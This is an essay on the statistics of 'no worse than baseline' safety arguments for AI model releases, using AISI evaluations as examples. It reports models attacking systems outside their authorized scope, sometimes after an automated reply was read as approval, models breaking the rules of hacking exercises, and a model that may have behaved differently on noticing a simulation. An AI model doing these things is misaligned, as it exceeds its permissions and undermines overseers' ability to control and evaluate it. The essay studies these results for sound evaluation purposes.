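A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose templates for writing them. They include marginal-risk arguments, in which the developer compares a new system with an existing one and infers that it is safe because it is "no worse than baseline". They think this approach is often necessary because AI evaluators may have no agreed set of correct answers to test against.

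A small observed gap isn't enough to show that a new model is no riskier than the old one. If an evaluator tests two systems on 200 synthetic cases each and both fail about 5% of the time, the 95% interval extends more than 4 percentage points on either side of the observed difference. With an observed gap of 0.2 points, the true increase in the failure rate could still be more than 4 points. Comparing the systems case by case on the same 200 cases would narrow the interval to about 3.3 points on either side if they disagreed on 5.5% of cases, but that is still too wide for a 2-point margin.

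The baseline can be a bigger problem than the sample. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often compare AI systems with existing human or automated ones that nobody formally certified. In a drug trial, the existing drug has normally beaten a placebo, so matching it is evidence that the new drug works. If a government office replaces an unvalidated way of assessing tenders with an AI system that is no worse, both may be unacceptable. Lee and colleagues also point out that an outside company may control updates to the underlying model, so the system's owner may be unable to repeat the comparison with the version it originally tested.

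### A test that found a more dangerous model

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison in which the newer model was plainly worse. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI placed it and two older models in a simulated security test and recorded whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The test involved no live systems, and OpenAI's filters designed to block such behaviour were off.

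The table uses an assumed 48 runs each, the smallest equal number that would produce the published percentages, with 14 and 3 attacks. It also includes an earlier AISI test of how often models broke the rules of hacking exercises, reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs, and the table uses 475 runs for the other models too, which is also an assumption.

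| Behaviour | Older model | Newer model | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Verdict at a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | GPT-5.4, 14.1% | GPT-5.5, 11.4% | −6.9 to +1.5 | Passes |
| Breaking the rules | GPT-5.5, 11.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.6% | −2.9 to +5.3 | Inconclusive |
| Unrequested attack | GPT-5.5, 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% | −2.2 to +16.8 | Inconclusive |
| Unrequested attack | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% | +7.7 to +37.5 | Inferior |

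The whole interval in the last row lies above the margin, so even 48 runs would show that Astra was unacceptably worse on this test. In the third row, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol would not be significant with the same number of runs. A developer using an ordinary significance test could therefore have reported no significant increase for Sol, one release before the rate reached 29.2%.

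The test conditions limit how far these results apply to ordinary use. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the older models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, which might have prevented some of the attacks. Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

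In its summary of the safety findings, OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope, but in AISI's test Astra was worse than Sol at staying within scope. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI and AISI tested different tasks. OpenAI gave AISI's external alignment evaluation its own section in the card, but a reader who saw only the summary could easily conclude that Astra was safer in every setting.

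When a test has become too easy, a newer model can also be more dangerous than the old one and still get the same score. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI asked models to break into, with their safeguards disabled and no human defenders. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The two Astra models therefore had the same success rate, but the median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. On the same budget, an attacker could make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

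### The case for present practice

Developers can reply that a system card describes test results without claiming to prove anything, so it is unfair to fault a card for failing a statistical test that its publisher never claimed to run. OpenAI states in the Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and in the GPT-5.5 card that its capability tests give only a lower bound.

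Release decisions also draw on other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe only partly on experience with earlier models. It also includes separate arguments about the models' hidden capabilities, the training process, monitoring and security. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Applying a fixed margin would not have led to that change.

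Developers can also use judgement, rather than a formal margin, to stop a release. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its scope and authorization, or at telling users what kind of work it had done. This is good evidence that developers act on some problems they find, but weaker evidence that they would notice or act on a small deterioration, the kind that adds up over successive releases.

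The defence works for a card that only lists scores. It is less convincing when a developer adds that a model is "on par" or that its safeguards are "as robust", because those are conclusions about the difference between two systems, and customers may rely on them. Developers already have the counts, so publishing them with an interval would take very little work.

A test large enough to pass would cost more to run. In a category like harassment, where both models fail about 20% of the time, a test with a 2-point margin and 90% power would need about 8,400 independent conversations per model. It may be unreasonable to expect that many carefully chosen conversations in all nine of OpenAI's categories. A developer could reserve tests this large for the gravest harms. In the other categories, it could publish the interval it has and say that the interval is too wide to show whether the new model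 is worse.
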